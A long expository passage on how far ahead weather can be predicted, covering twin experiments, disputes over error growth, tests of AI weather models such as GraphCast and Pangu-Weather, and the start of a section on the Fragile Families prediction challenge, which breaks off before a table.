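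More recent scores use other thresholds. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) tracks how long the anomaly correlation of a single forecast stays above 0.8. It found no clear recent rise, partly because swings within and between years hide small gains, and partly because ensembles have improved more than single forecasts. In 2024, ECMWF reported that its ensemble's score for temperatures about 1.5 km above Europe had, for the first time, stayed above a chosen threshold more than ten days into the forecast. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the following year brought the largest improvement in over a decade.

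ECMWF also issues forecasts from AIFS, an AI model trained on past weather. The single-forecast version became fully operational in February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025), and the ensemble version followed in July (Kocsis and Baran, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, 2026). ECMWF finds that, for most variables, AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than its physics-based model out to 15 days. For rain and snow, AIFS adds up to one day of lead time. Its grid is coarser, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, and it tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones. ECMWF put a second version into operation in May 2026. A gain of up to a day would leave the practical limit a little past ten days, still well short of two weeks.

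### The 1966 estimate

The two-week figure appeared in the National Research Council's *The Feasibility of a Global Observation and Analysis Experiment* (1966). *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024) notes that meteorologists usually credit the figure to Lorenz's work of 1969. The panel behind the 1966 report, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, slightly changed the starting states of early models of the global atmosphere and watched the differences grow.

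*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces the limit to a model that Mintz and Arakawa had built at the University of California, Los Angeles. Errors in the model doubled about every five days, and from this rate the panel extrapolated a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

The two-week figure follows from the logarithmic law. If errors double every five days, they grow eightfold in 15 days, so two weeks is roughly the horizon for a forecaster whose starting error is an eighth of the maximum. If better instruments halved that error, the horizon would be 20 days by the same reasoning. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) likewise explains that the figure depended on the size of starting errors at the time. The panel had therefore estimated a practical limit, although people later quoted it as an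 intrinsic one.

Other runs from the same period produced different results. Shen and colleagues quote a passage in which weather in the Northern Hemisphere became completely unpredictable after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the form of the initial disturbance. In a model by Joseph Smagorinsky, small errors grew only slowly for the first 30 days because the simulated weather was almost periodic. The panel thought this was unlike the real atmosphere, which is nearly always unstable somewhere. Lorenz's 1969 calculation gave a limit of 16.8 days in one configuration, and elsewhere he wrote of "perhaps three weeks".

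Shen and colleagues call the two-week figure the "Predictability Limit Hypothesis" and compare it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They argue that both are empirical regularities, not fundamental physics. This criticism is fair for the 1966 extrapolation but weaker for later estimates, which came from much better models with faster error growth. Buizza and Leutbecher list error-doubling times of five days in 1966, three in 1969, about two in 1982 and as little as one and a half in 2002. Faster growth alone would have shortened the useful range of forecasts, but starting errors were shrinking too. After correction for bias, the model behind the 2002 figure even showed some skill up to about three weeks ahead.

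### A twin experiment with a modern model

Half a century after Charney's panel ran early twin experiments, Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's operational model, which had a 9 km grid. They ran ten-member ensembles for 20 days from each of six dates, three consecutive days in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one version, the differences between the members' starting states were about as large as the uncertainty in ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere. In the other, the researchers cut those differences to 10% to represent nearly perfect measurement. Every run used the same model without random changes to its physics, so all the spread came from the starting states.

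With realistic starting errors, the spread in winds at the 500-hPa level stopped growing after 10 to 12 days. With errors a tenth as large, it stopped growing after 14 to 15 days. By the 0.6 standard, the forecast horizon was about 10 days with realistic errors and 13 to 15 days with the smaller ones, which led to the conclusion that better measurements could extend the horizon by up to five days.

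A pair of 15-day forecasts from 24 December illustrates the loss of predictability. The main forecast missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe. The second, which started from almost the same state, had slightly mild weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States. The two forecasts differed from each other about as much as the main one differed from the actual weather.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the spread with a simple equation:

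dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a fraction of its maximum, and α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems. The constant β is the rate at which small-scale processes, such as thunderstorm convection, add error even when ε is zero. The factor (1 − ε) stops the growth when the error reaches its maximum.

The prediction horizon is finite because of β. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.001 per day, and a starting error with 1% of the maximum energy, the equation gives these times for the error to reach half its maximum:

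| Size of starting error | Days, with β | Days, if β were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| One tenth | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| One hundredth | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Zero | 12.4 | unlimited |

The first tenfold improvement in measurement adds three and a half days to the forecast range, and the second adds about two hours. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their fitted values, that improvements beyond the first tenfold cut might add only hours or minutes. Smaller improvements are still worthwhile now. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting today's starting errors by 20% would gain about one day, and halving them would gain about two.

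The two-week limit applies only to large weather systems. In the ensembles with reduced errors, features smaller than 200 km became unpredictable in less than 3 days, those smaller than 400 km in less than 5, and those smaller than 1,000 km in less than 10. Even with nearly perfect measurements, a farmer can't know two weeks ahead whether a particular thunderstorm will hit the wheat.

The six starting dates fell in two clusters, so they cover only two spells of weather, although the results were similar in both hemispheres. To check the model, the researchers also ran a single pair of twin simulations in an American model with a 3 km grid. Tiny errors again took three to five days to grow as large as today's uncertainty about the starting state. This pair ran for only ten days, so it supports the early part of the growth curve but can't confirm when the errors stop growing.

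### Reducing the starting error further

Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, tested the diminishing returns of reducing starting errors. They made five runs from each of 12 starting dates spread over a year, then repeated the runs with the starting errors cut to 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of their realistic size. Their model had a coarser 40 km grid, so they added random variation to its treatment of convection to represent clouds the grid could not resolve. Each run lasted 31 days, long enough for the errors to stop growing.

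Cutting errors in the starting state to 0.1% of their present size extended predictability by four to five days, but almost all of that gain came from the first cut, to 10%. This is because errors of today's size grow mostly through large-scale motions in which clouds play little part. Once starting errors are below about a tenth of that size, they grow mainly through the heat released as water condenses in clouds, and then spread to larger scales. This agrees with Durran and Gingrich's suggestion that errors in the large-scale pattern often limit today's forecasts.

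The close match with Zhang and colleagues' result is encouraging, especially since Selz and colleagues covered all seasons. However, the two experiments were not fully independent, because both took their starting errors from the same ECMWF system.

In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, Judt (2018) began with far smaller errors, random temperature noise of about a hundredth of a degree. The model's 4 km grid let it simulate most large convective clouds directly. For about two days, errors grew through convection and other small-scale processes. From then until about day 13, they grew along with the large storm systems of the middle latitudes. Judt estimated a global limit of two to three weeks, but used only three pairs of runs, the longest lasting 20 days.

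The limit varies by region. In Judt's *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020), the tropics remained predictable for more than 20 days, longer than the middle latitudes or the poles. Judt concluded that current forecasts are furthest from their limit in the tropics, and that models able to simulate individual storms could help close the gap. For now, tropical forecasts benefit little from the longer limit. *Scales of predictability at different latitudes* describes the tropics as lacking short-term predictability and recommends using methods based on longer-term statistical patterns instead.

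### The dispute over model error

In 2020, Žagar and Szunyogh published a comment criticizing the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They pointed out that it left out two features of ECMWF's operational ensemble, extra disturbances chosen because they grow quickly and random changes that represent model errors. Without these, the experiment's spread might not grow as real forecast errors do. They also suspected that reducing the initial errors helped midlatitude forecasts mainly by improving the starting state in the tropics and at large scales, where the original errors were greatest.

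Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that intrinsic predictability assumes a perfect model by definition. With random model errors, they could not have told whether the spread came from those errors or from the atmosphere's own dynamics. To check the practical limit, they compared their results with archived forecasts from ECMWF's full 50-member ensemble. The ECMWF spread grew faster at first, but after two days the growth rates were nearly the same. Ten of the 50 members gave almost the same spread as all 50. The researchers called the objection about the tropics speculative and cited earlier work in which tiny errors at large and small scales soon grew in much the same way.

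The reply is right about the definition, but Sun and colleagues also conceded that better measurements alone will "surely not" deliver the extra five days, because the model has to become nearly perfect too. The original paper called for better models but did not state this condition outright. A weather service that paid only for satellites should therefore expect to gain less than the twin experiments suggest.

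The exchange also shows that identifying the source of error growth depends on the design of the experiment, not on how well a curve fits. Žagar and Szunyogh preferred a different equation for error growth, which Sun and colleagues showed was mathematically equivalent to their own. Žagar and Szunyogh had fitted theirs to operational forecasts, so the term corresponding to β included model error. In the twin experiment, the same term represented errors spreading up from small scales.

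### Longer horizons for ensembles and averages

Forecasters can improve a weak forecast by shrinking it toward climatology. Multiplying the forecast anomaly by its correlation ρ with the observed anomaly reduces the mean squared error from 2σ²(1 − ρ) to σ²(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.3, the raw forecast has an error of 1.4σ², which is worse than climatology's σ², while the scaled forecast has an error of 0.91σ², which is slightly better. Averaging an ensemble has a similar effect, because anomalies cancel where the rollouts disagree.

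Buizza and Leutbecher measured what they call the forecast skill horizon, the lead time at which an ensemble stops being more skilful than climatology. They scored a year of ECMWF's 32-day ensemble forecasts, corrected for known bias, using the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual outcome. They counted the ensemble as skilful only while its advantage over climatology passed a strict significance test. For weather at a particular place and moment, the horizon was 16 to 23 days. It was considerably longer for averages over large areas or long periods.

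These figures are consistent with the two-week limit for single forecasts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They measure something different, which is closer to the strict meaning of a prediction horizon. An advantage can be statistically significant but too small to change a decision. At a correlation of 0.2, even the best use of a forecast reduces the squared error by only 4%.

Forecasters can predict slow, large patterns further ahead than ordinary weather, which gives planners more notice. In work cited by Buizza and Leutbecher, ECMWF's 2013 system skilfully predicted the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical rain that moves eastward around the globe over one to two months, up to about 27 days ahead. That range had grown by about a day each year since 2004. Forecasters can predict the sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. Progress is slower for ordinary weather.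 In 2025, ECMWF saw its forecasts of average conditions improve for two weeks ahead, but less for weeks three and four.

The longest estimate is 129 days, give or take a week. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes how Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth reached it by calculating how long sunlight takes to replace all the energy in the atmosphere. They reason that sunlight brings in quantum randomness, so no information about the starting state can remain once all the energy has been replaced. Their estimate is at most an upper limit, because it leaves out chaotic error growth, which could erase the useful information much sooner.

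### The model's horizon and the atmosphere's

A twin experiment gives the atmosphere's prediction horizon only if errors grow in its model as they do in the real atmosphere. *Predictability Revisited* (Toth, Feng and Pena, 2017) concludes that researchers apparently can't address intrinsic predictability directly with imperfect models.

How a model handles clouds and moisture can change the measured limit. When Selz and colleagues removed the random element from their model's convection, the predictable period became 5 to 10% longer, or about a day on a two-week horizon, but only when starting errors were small. Leaving out moisture altogether has a larger effect. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which small random disturbances shrank for the first 36 hours in a dry model but grew rapidly in a moist one. Very simple models can be even further off. An Encyclopedia.pub entry mentions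 an extended version of Lorenz's 1965 model in which errors took about 100 days to stop growing.

Nobody knows for certain whether today's models make the forecasting limit too long or too short. Zhang and colleagues think that finer models will probably include more small-scale instability, which would mean their two-week estimate is slightly too long. They acknowledge that newly resolved processes could instead lengthen the limit, as Lorenz suggested in 1982. Sun and colleagues add that the estimate might change once global models have grids finer than about 1 km and fully resolve convection. None of the present models does this yet, so their agreement is only limited evidence that the estimate is right.

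Lorenz tried to avoid using models by searching weather records for analogues, pairs of past dates on which the atmosphere looked much the same. Each pair would be a natural twin experiment with the atmosphere's real physics. But Shen and colleagues explain that the record was too short to contain very close pairs. Lorenz had to assume a formula to extrapolate from large differences to small ones, and he estimated that small differences double in less than three days.

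Future forecasts could test the limit. If the twin experiments are right, single midlatitude forecasts should never score above 0.6 on average for much more than two weeks, however good the instruments and models become. At the historical rate of one day per decade, forecasters would need 30 to 50 years to reach that limit. However, researchers using GraphCast, an AI weather model, have already reported skill beyond 30 days.

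## What AI weather models reveal about the limit

Researchers estimated the two-week limit with models that solve physical equations for air, heat and moisture. GraphCast and other learned simulators instead learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Some researchers have used these learned models to argue that the limit is much longer than two weeks. Others have found that the same models don't reproduce the fast error growth thought to cause the limit.

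### How a learned weather model works

AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps between them. Most use about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write such a model as

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x is the state of the global atmosphere, NN is a neural network, and the time step Δt is often 6 to 24 hours. During training, the network predicts the next state for many moments in the record, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average error. Longer forecasts are rollouts, which repeat the prediction step. GraphCast predicts six hours ahead at each step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

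A computer can also trace the error in a neural network's forecast back through every step to calculate how changing each number in the starting state would have altered that error. The same calculation is possible with physics-based models, but much slower.

### Fitting the start to the weather that followed

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used this calculation to look for better starting states. They took 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, a year that GraphCast had not trained on. For each one, they ran a two-day forecast from the ERA5 state, compared it with what ERA5 recorded over those two days, and moved the starting state slightly in the direction that reduced the error:

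new start = old start − η × ∂L/∂(start)

L is the average squared error over the whole forecast, and η sets the size of the adjustment. After about 100 rounds, they lengthened the forecast by three days and continued from the improved starting state.

Ten days ahead, forecasts from the adjusted starting conditions had 86% less error on average than ordinary forecasts, and every case improved by at least 77%. The researchers fitted all 732 starting conditions to 14 days of weather, and 61 of them to 32 days. In the longer fits, the anomaly correlation for the 500-hPa height stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the advantage over ordinary forecasts stayed statistically significant for 33 days. The adjustments were no larger than the normal uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere.

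The method uses weather data from the same period it forecasts. To improve the starting state for 13 March, Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather until the middle of April, and all 27.5 days of useful skill fall within those 32 days. They call the result an existence proof because it shows that good starting states exist, but nobody knows how to find them in time for a real forecast.

The paper's data suggest this would be hard. A forecaster could in principle add the average of all 732 adjustments to every forecast's starting conditions in advance, but this reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the benefit came from corrections specific to the day, and these changed within a day or two.

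In the forecasts fitted to 14 days, errors after day 14 grew about as they do early in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage was gone by about day 30. The advantage therefore lasted roughly 16 days beyond the last weather used in the fit, which is broadly consistent with the conventional limit.

### Why a good fit need not mean a distant horizon

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale errors ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state should give a good forecast four weeks ahead. Since some starting states do, they think small-scale errors may affect large weather systems only weakly.

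Chaos theory offers another explanation. Mathematicians have proved that, in an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a sequence of states breaks the system's rules slightly at every step, some exact trajectory of the system stays close to the whole sequence. This is called "shadowing". Real weather is such a sequence relative to GraphCast's rules, since it departs from them slightly every six hours. No theorem covers GraphCast itself, but a starting state from which its forecast tracks the weather for a month could exist even if unpredictable thunderstorms were disturbing the real atmosphere all that time.

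Sensitive dependence makes such a start easier to construct in hindsight. Suppose a cluster of storms shifts the jet stream on day 10. If errors double daily, a change about a thousandth as large on day 0 grows into the same shift. Someone who already knows about the storms can build that change into the start, but a forecaster on day 0 has no reason to.

The computing requirements fit this account. Vonich and Hakim limited most of their fits to 14 days because longer ones needed adjustments too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The 32-day fits required 64-bit numbers, and their adjustments were finer than any thermometer will ever measure.

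Still, the fit was a demanding test of GraphCast. The number of adjustable starting values was only 1.6% of the number of values they had to match over 32 days, so the method couldn't simply have memorised the weather. GraphCast must represent the movement of large weather systems quite well to have passed. Both this experiment and *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) used a small version of GraphCast with grid points about 110 km apart, so their findings apply only to large weather systems.

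### Correcting the atmosphere or correcting the model

Adjusting the starting conditions can improve a GraphCast forecast either by bringing them closer to the true state of the atmosphere or by adding an error that cancels one of the model's own. To tell these apart, Vonich and Hakim ran a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same 732 adjusted starts. Four days ahead, the adjustments reduced Pangu-Weather's error by an average of 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and they made some Pangu-Weather forecasts worse.

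Part of the gap comes from technical differences between the models. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states that GraphCast uses, it has no input for vertical wind, and its finer grid required interpolation. Even so, much of the improvement seems specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim had thought otherwise after a 2024 study of a single event, the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, but they changed their minds after seeing the results from the larger sample. In the 2024 study, the two models had improved by similar amounts.

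More worryingly, the adjustments may work like adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Vonich and Hakim reply that adversarial attacks are meant to increase a network's error, while they were reducing it. This reply is weak because many attacks also reduce an error, measured against a false answer that the attacker has chosen. They also point out, more convincingly, that a start had to produce 56 correct states in a row and that running ten times as many rounds hardly improved the result.

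On average, the adjustments also strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloons independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. The method worked equally well in 12 cases that used a different reanalysis, MERRA-2. However, outside experts quoted in Science magazine (Voosen, 2025, *30 day forecast*) cautioned that the adjusted starting conditions may not be true states of the atmosphere. Some of the adjustment most likely corrects errors in ERA5, which would be good news for practical forecasting, but a larger part probably compensates for errors in GraphCast.

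### Tiny errors in AI models

In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether tiny errors grow realistically in Pangu-Weather, and found that they do not. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they extended the test to six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network for clouds and other small processes.

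Selz and Craig's twin experiment used five runs per model instead of two. All runs started from 26 June 2021, when strong thunderstorms were active over North America, and their starting states differed by 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. For comparison, they used ICON, a physics-based model, on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to simulate large storm clouds directly.

In ICON, the variance in wind between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. The growth began at small scales where rain was falling, and air flowing out of the storms carried it further. After about two days, the growth slowed, and the variance doubled roughly once a day.

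None of the AI models reproduced this sequence. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, errors grew slowly from the start, in the same places as the much larger errors of everyday forecasts. In GraphCast, FourCastNet, NeuralGCM and GenCast, errors grew faster early on, but they were spread evenly over the map, with no connection to rain. Selz and Craig traced this early growth to the graphics processors (GPUs) on which these models normally run. GPUs often round numbers more coarsely to save time, and the rounding errors were larger than the tiny differences being tested. On ordinary processors (CPUs), the evenly spread error disappeared from FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and shrank about fivefold in GraphCast.

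Selz and Craig then varied the size of the starting differences from 100% of the usual uncertainty down to 0.1%, and ran each model for 45 days. They counted a forecast as lost once the spread reached a quarter of its maximum.

| Model | Limit as starting errors shrink |
|---|---|
| ICON, on grids of 20, 40 and 80 km | 12 to 13 days |
| GraphCast on GPUs | about 15 days, caused by numerical noise |
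| GraphCast on CPUs | about 17 days, caused by numerical noise |
| NeuralGCM on GPUs | about 17 days, caused by numerical noise |
| NeuralGCM on CPUs | none |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | none |

A researcher who had only NeuralGCM could thus conclude that the atmosphere has a 17-day prediction limit or no limit, depending on the processor used. Anyone who saw only the GPU result might think it confirmed the conventional theory.

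The tests all used one starting date, and the 2.5 km version of ICON needed too much computing power for the 45-day runs. ICON is also a model, so disagreement with it doesn't prove an AI model wrong. But ICON showed the same pattern even on an 80 km grid, where its output was about as smooth as most of the AI models' output. So blurred output alone can't explain why fast growth is missing in the AI models.

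These failures hardly matter for daily forecasts. Real starting errors are a thousand times larger than the ones in this test, and after two days the errors in every model grew at a similar rate. An AI model can forecast tomorrow's weather very well and still produce a wrong estimate of how far ahead a nearly perfect forecast could reach.

Some newer models learn to produce an ensemble of forecasts, which ought to make them better at representing uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50-member ensembles from four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over five days. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. But the models had difficulty reproducing the fast early growth of errors at small scales, and the three without a physical core also moved energy between scales incorrectly.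 In AIFS and GenCast, energy built up in small features instead of draining away.

This is weaker evidence about fast growth than the experiment by Selz and Craig. Three of the four ensembles began with small-scale differences already at their maximum, so they had no room to grow. Only the ensemble version of NeuralGCM began well below the maximum, and it did not catch up. Chen and colleagues also used the same June date.

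### Models that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models to run backwards in time, keeping everything else the same. The network receives today's weather and predicts yesterday's, then the previous day's, and so on.

This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information. Heat spreading along a metal bar is a simple example. A temperature ripple with wavenumber k fades as e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how well the bar conducts heat, so the finest ripples vanish first. When the calculation runs backwards, the same ripple grows as e^(+κk²t), and tiny errors in the finest ripples soon overwhelm the result. Chaotic systems with friction behave similarly. In Lorenz's three equations, errors grow 16 times as fast backwards as forwards.

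Yet the backward AI model made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forward model. Its errors also grew smoothly, although physics suggests they should have exploded. The gap between the two models was largest in the tropics, where friction and mixing have the strongest effect, so the networks had learned something about the direction of time, but the weather they had learned was much closer to reversible than real weather is.

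Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the surprising accuracy of AI forecasts, the successful backcasts and the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining, the omission of small or fast details from a model or its training data. The ERA5 training data come from a model with a 31 km grid, and the networks usually get them only at intervals of 6 to 24 hours. Most of a thunderstorm's life falls between the grid points or time steps. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of storms on the jet stream, but the data leave out how a small error in one storm grows.

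### A test where the truth is known

To check this explanation, the researchers turned to a system devised by Lorenz in the 1990s, for which exact data are available at every scale. It has eight slow variables X, which stand for large weather patterns, and 32 fast variables Y attached to each of them. With the constants the researchers chose, the equations are

dX_i/dt = X_{i−1}(X_{i+1} − X_{i−2}) − X_i + 20 − (Y_{i,1} + … + Y_{i,32})

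dY_{i,j}/dt = −100 Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2} − Y_{i,j−1}) − 10 Y_{i,j} + X_i

The terms −X and −10Y act as friction, which is ten times stronger on the fast variables. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

They trained networks of identical design on different versions of the data. Some were given only the slow variables and others all 264, at intervals of one, five or ten steps of the program that solves the equations. They then measured how fast tiny errors grew in the slow variables. The last column below applies the logarithmic law to their Lyapunov exponents.

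| Source of the rollout | Lyapunov exponent (per time unit) | Apparent gain from a start ten times as accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The true equations | 21.9 | 13 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, every step | 26.8 | 10 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables, every step | 3.1 | 3.8 days |
| Network trained on slow variables, every tenth step | 2.8 | 4.1 days |

The network trained on the coarsest data understated the growth of tiny errors by a factor of about eight. The true equations are known here, so we can be sure the network is wrong. Training on all the variables restored fast error growth and made the backcasts blow up, as they should.

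The result is also evidence about why AI weather models lack fast growth. Selz and Craig had pointed to errors in the training data. Reanalyses differ from the true atmosphere by the full amount of the usual uncertainty, so a network can't learn from them what a difference 0.1% as large would do. These errors may well be part of the problem, but they can't be all of it, because the slow-variable data contained no measurement errors and the networks still missed the fast growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues got the same result with networks trained on the output of PlaSim, a simplified climate model.

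### Whether coarse data improve forecasts

One claim is that AI forecasts improve when the data leaves out detail. In the Lorenz system, the network with the coarsest data forecast the slow variables about seven times more accurately than the one with complete data. In a physics-based model, a finer grid usually helps because it replaces rough approximations of clouds with direct calculation. A network can learn the average effect of clouds from the data without picking up their fast-growing errors.

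The researchers found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally combine them, using the longest steps wherever possible. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network alone, the useful lead time fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour one. Small errors also grew much faster with the shorter step, and the smaller the error, the faster it grew.

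Both comparisons are confounded because the 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day, so its own errors can accumulate over 24 times as many steps. It also produced small-scale features that ERA5 barely contains and behaved unphysically near the poles, and its errors did not necessarily grow where rain was falling. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report these problems themselves and call the growth only "butterfly-like".

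In the Lorenz system, a network given complete data had to predict 33 times as many variables as a network of the same size given coarse data. Its error in the slow variables was about seven times as large even after a single step of equal length, so its poorer forecasts could partly reflect a harder learning task. The evidence that coarse data hide fast error growth is therefore stronger than the evidence that hiding it makes AI forecasts good.

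### Rollouts that look like weather

An AI model can keep simulating weather long after its output has stopped being a useful forecast. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of nine AI models by running them for two years from 1 January 2021. Despite the paper's title, the experiment didn't measure forecasting skill. FourCastNet's values started to grow exponentially within nine days, and GraphCast's after 9 to 15 months, depending on the variable. Pangu-Weather's values never grew exponentially, but they stopped following the seasons and settled into a state that no longer changed. Aurora was the most stable, and its temperatures followed the seasons throughout.

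Aurora remains stable even when its starting state is wrong. Lehmann and colleagues added heavy random noise to the starting state, and the model turned it back into realistic weather within a few days. It did the same when they replaced the starting state with a picture of a cat. When they supplied January's weather with a date in June, Aurora drifted to summer conditions within days. A realistic map on day 30 is therefore no evidence that the rollout still contains information about day 0.

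Short-range accuracy was also a poor guide to long-run behaviour. As a small version of Aurora was trained, its six-hour error fell steadily, but its seasonal cycle improved unevenly, and the two were only moderately correlated. In ten-year rollouts, Aurora's hot extremes were too mild. A planner who needs a simulator's long-run climate statistics has to test them directly.

Another response is to stop predicting details that can't be predicted. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere between two weeks and two months ahead. Its skill was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and it did better on several measures in weeks five and six. This deliberate coarse-graining extends forecasts of slow patterns but doesn't predict which days will be wet.

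### Two readings of the evidence

Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere is more predictable than meteorologists believed. In their view, AI models lack fast small-scale error growth because it has little influence on large weather systems, and physics-based models exaggerate it. Selz and Craig lean towards the view that AI models understate error growth and that physics-based models remain the better guide to the limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are closer to Selz and Craig, but they warn that the accepted account of error growth relies heavily on physics-based simulations with known faults.

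The second reading has more support at present. In the Lorenz system, networks trained on coarse data missed fast error growth that was certainly present, so the absence of such growth in GraphCast is weak evidence that the real atmosphere lacks it. The month-long fits depend on knowing the month's weather in advance. AI models also give different estimates of the limit, and sometimes the same model gives a different estimate on another processor. This evidence doesn't show that the limit is exactly two weeks, since the physics-based estimates have their own weaknesses.

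Further experiments could distinguish between the two readings. Vonich and Hakim suggest running a physics-based model from the fitted starting conditions. If its forecasts were still good after three weeks on a grid fine enough to simulate storms, the case for a longer limit would be much stronger. A method that found such starting conditions without using later weather would be stronger evidence still, and forecasters could use it immediately.

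### When a simulator misstates its own horizon

Forecast accuracy, which planners usually use to judge a simulator, is a poor guide to its prediction horizon, because forecasts begin with errors of ordinary size and the intrinsic limit depends on the growth of much smaller errors. Pangu-Weather was among the first AI models to outperform ECMWF's leading physics-based model, though only slightly, yet twin experiments in it indicate no intrinsic limit.

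A weather service that used a model like Pangu-Weather to decide whether to buy better instruments could spend money on instruments that wouldn't deliver most of the expected gain. In such a model, each tenfold cut in measurement error gains about as much as the last, which would suggest that a thousandfold cut extends useful forecasts by about twelve days. In the physics-based runs by Selz, Riemer and Craig, a thousandfold cut gained only four to five days.

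A planner can easily check for hardware noise by starting two runs from exactly the same state and seeing whether they separate. It is also easy to repeat a twin experiment with several sizes of starting error, which shows whether smaller errors grow faster, and on a second processor, which shows whether the result depends on rounding. The Lorenz experiment suggests a more thorough test, which is to take a system whose true horizon is known, remove the same kinds of detail that the real training data lacks, and measure how far a network trained on the remainder overstates the horizon.

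A planner can search for the best actions in a simulator with the same gradient method used to fit the starting states, adjusting the actions instead. The plan it finds may depend on the simulator's faults, just as part of the improvement in GraphCast did not carry over to Pangu-Weather. Testing the plan in a second simulator, built differently, gives a rough idea of how much of the benefit is real.

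Weather researchers can make these comparisons because they have physical equations and models that resolve individual storms. People who simulate careers, households or economies often have only surveys taken years apart. A network trained on those surveys could make lives look smoother and more predictable than they are, because the data leave out what happened between surveys.

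## Mass prediction challenges on life outcomes

Nobody has equations for how a child grows up, so social scientists can't estimate the predictability of a life by running twin experiments in a trusted model. They can still measure practical predictability, for example by giving many researchers the same data about people's pasts, asking them to predict the same later outcomes, and seeing how close the best predictions come.

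### The common task method

In a mass prediction challenge, an organiser chooses the outcomes and gives every team the same dataset, but keeps some of the answers hidden. The teams may use any technique. The organiser then scores all the predictions on the hidden cases, called the holdout, with a single measure of error. Machine-learning researchers call this design the common task method. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) brought it to the study of families in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

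Organizers have to hide the answers because a flexible model can fit accidents in its training data and then fail on new cases. A high score on the hidden answers can't come from that kind of overfitting. If many teams all score badly, the failure is hard to blame on one team's lack of skill.

A common score is the holdout R²:

holdout R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Both sums run over the hidden cases, where y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the data the teams learned from. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average for everybody scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. The average serves as the climatology, so a forecaster whose best R² is 0 has reached the prediction horizon for those data and methods.

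### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed mothers, fathers, teachers and eventually the children, and visited homes to test vocabulary, measure height and weight, and observe the neighbourhood. By the time the children were 9, the researchers had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

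In 2017, the age-15 data existed but outside researchers had not yet seen them, so a fair contest was possible. Salganik and colleagues chose six outcomes: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, and whether the family was evicted, the main caregiver lost a job, or the caregiver took part in job training. Teams received these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. This was easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster working when the children were 9 would have had no age-15 outcomes to learn from.

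The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. The last column below converts each R² into the reduction in typical (root-mean-square) error compared with guessing the average.

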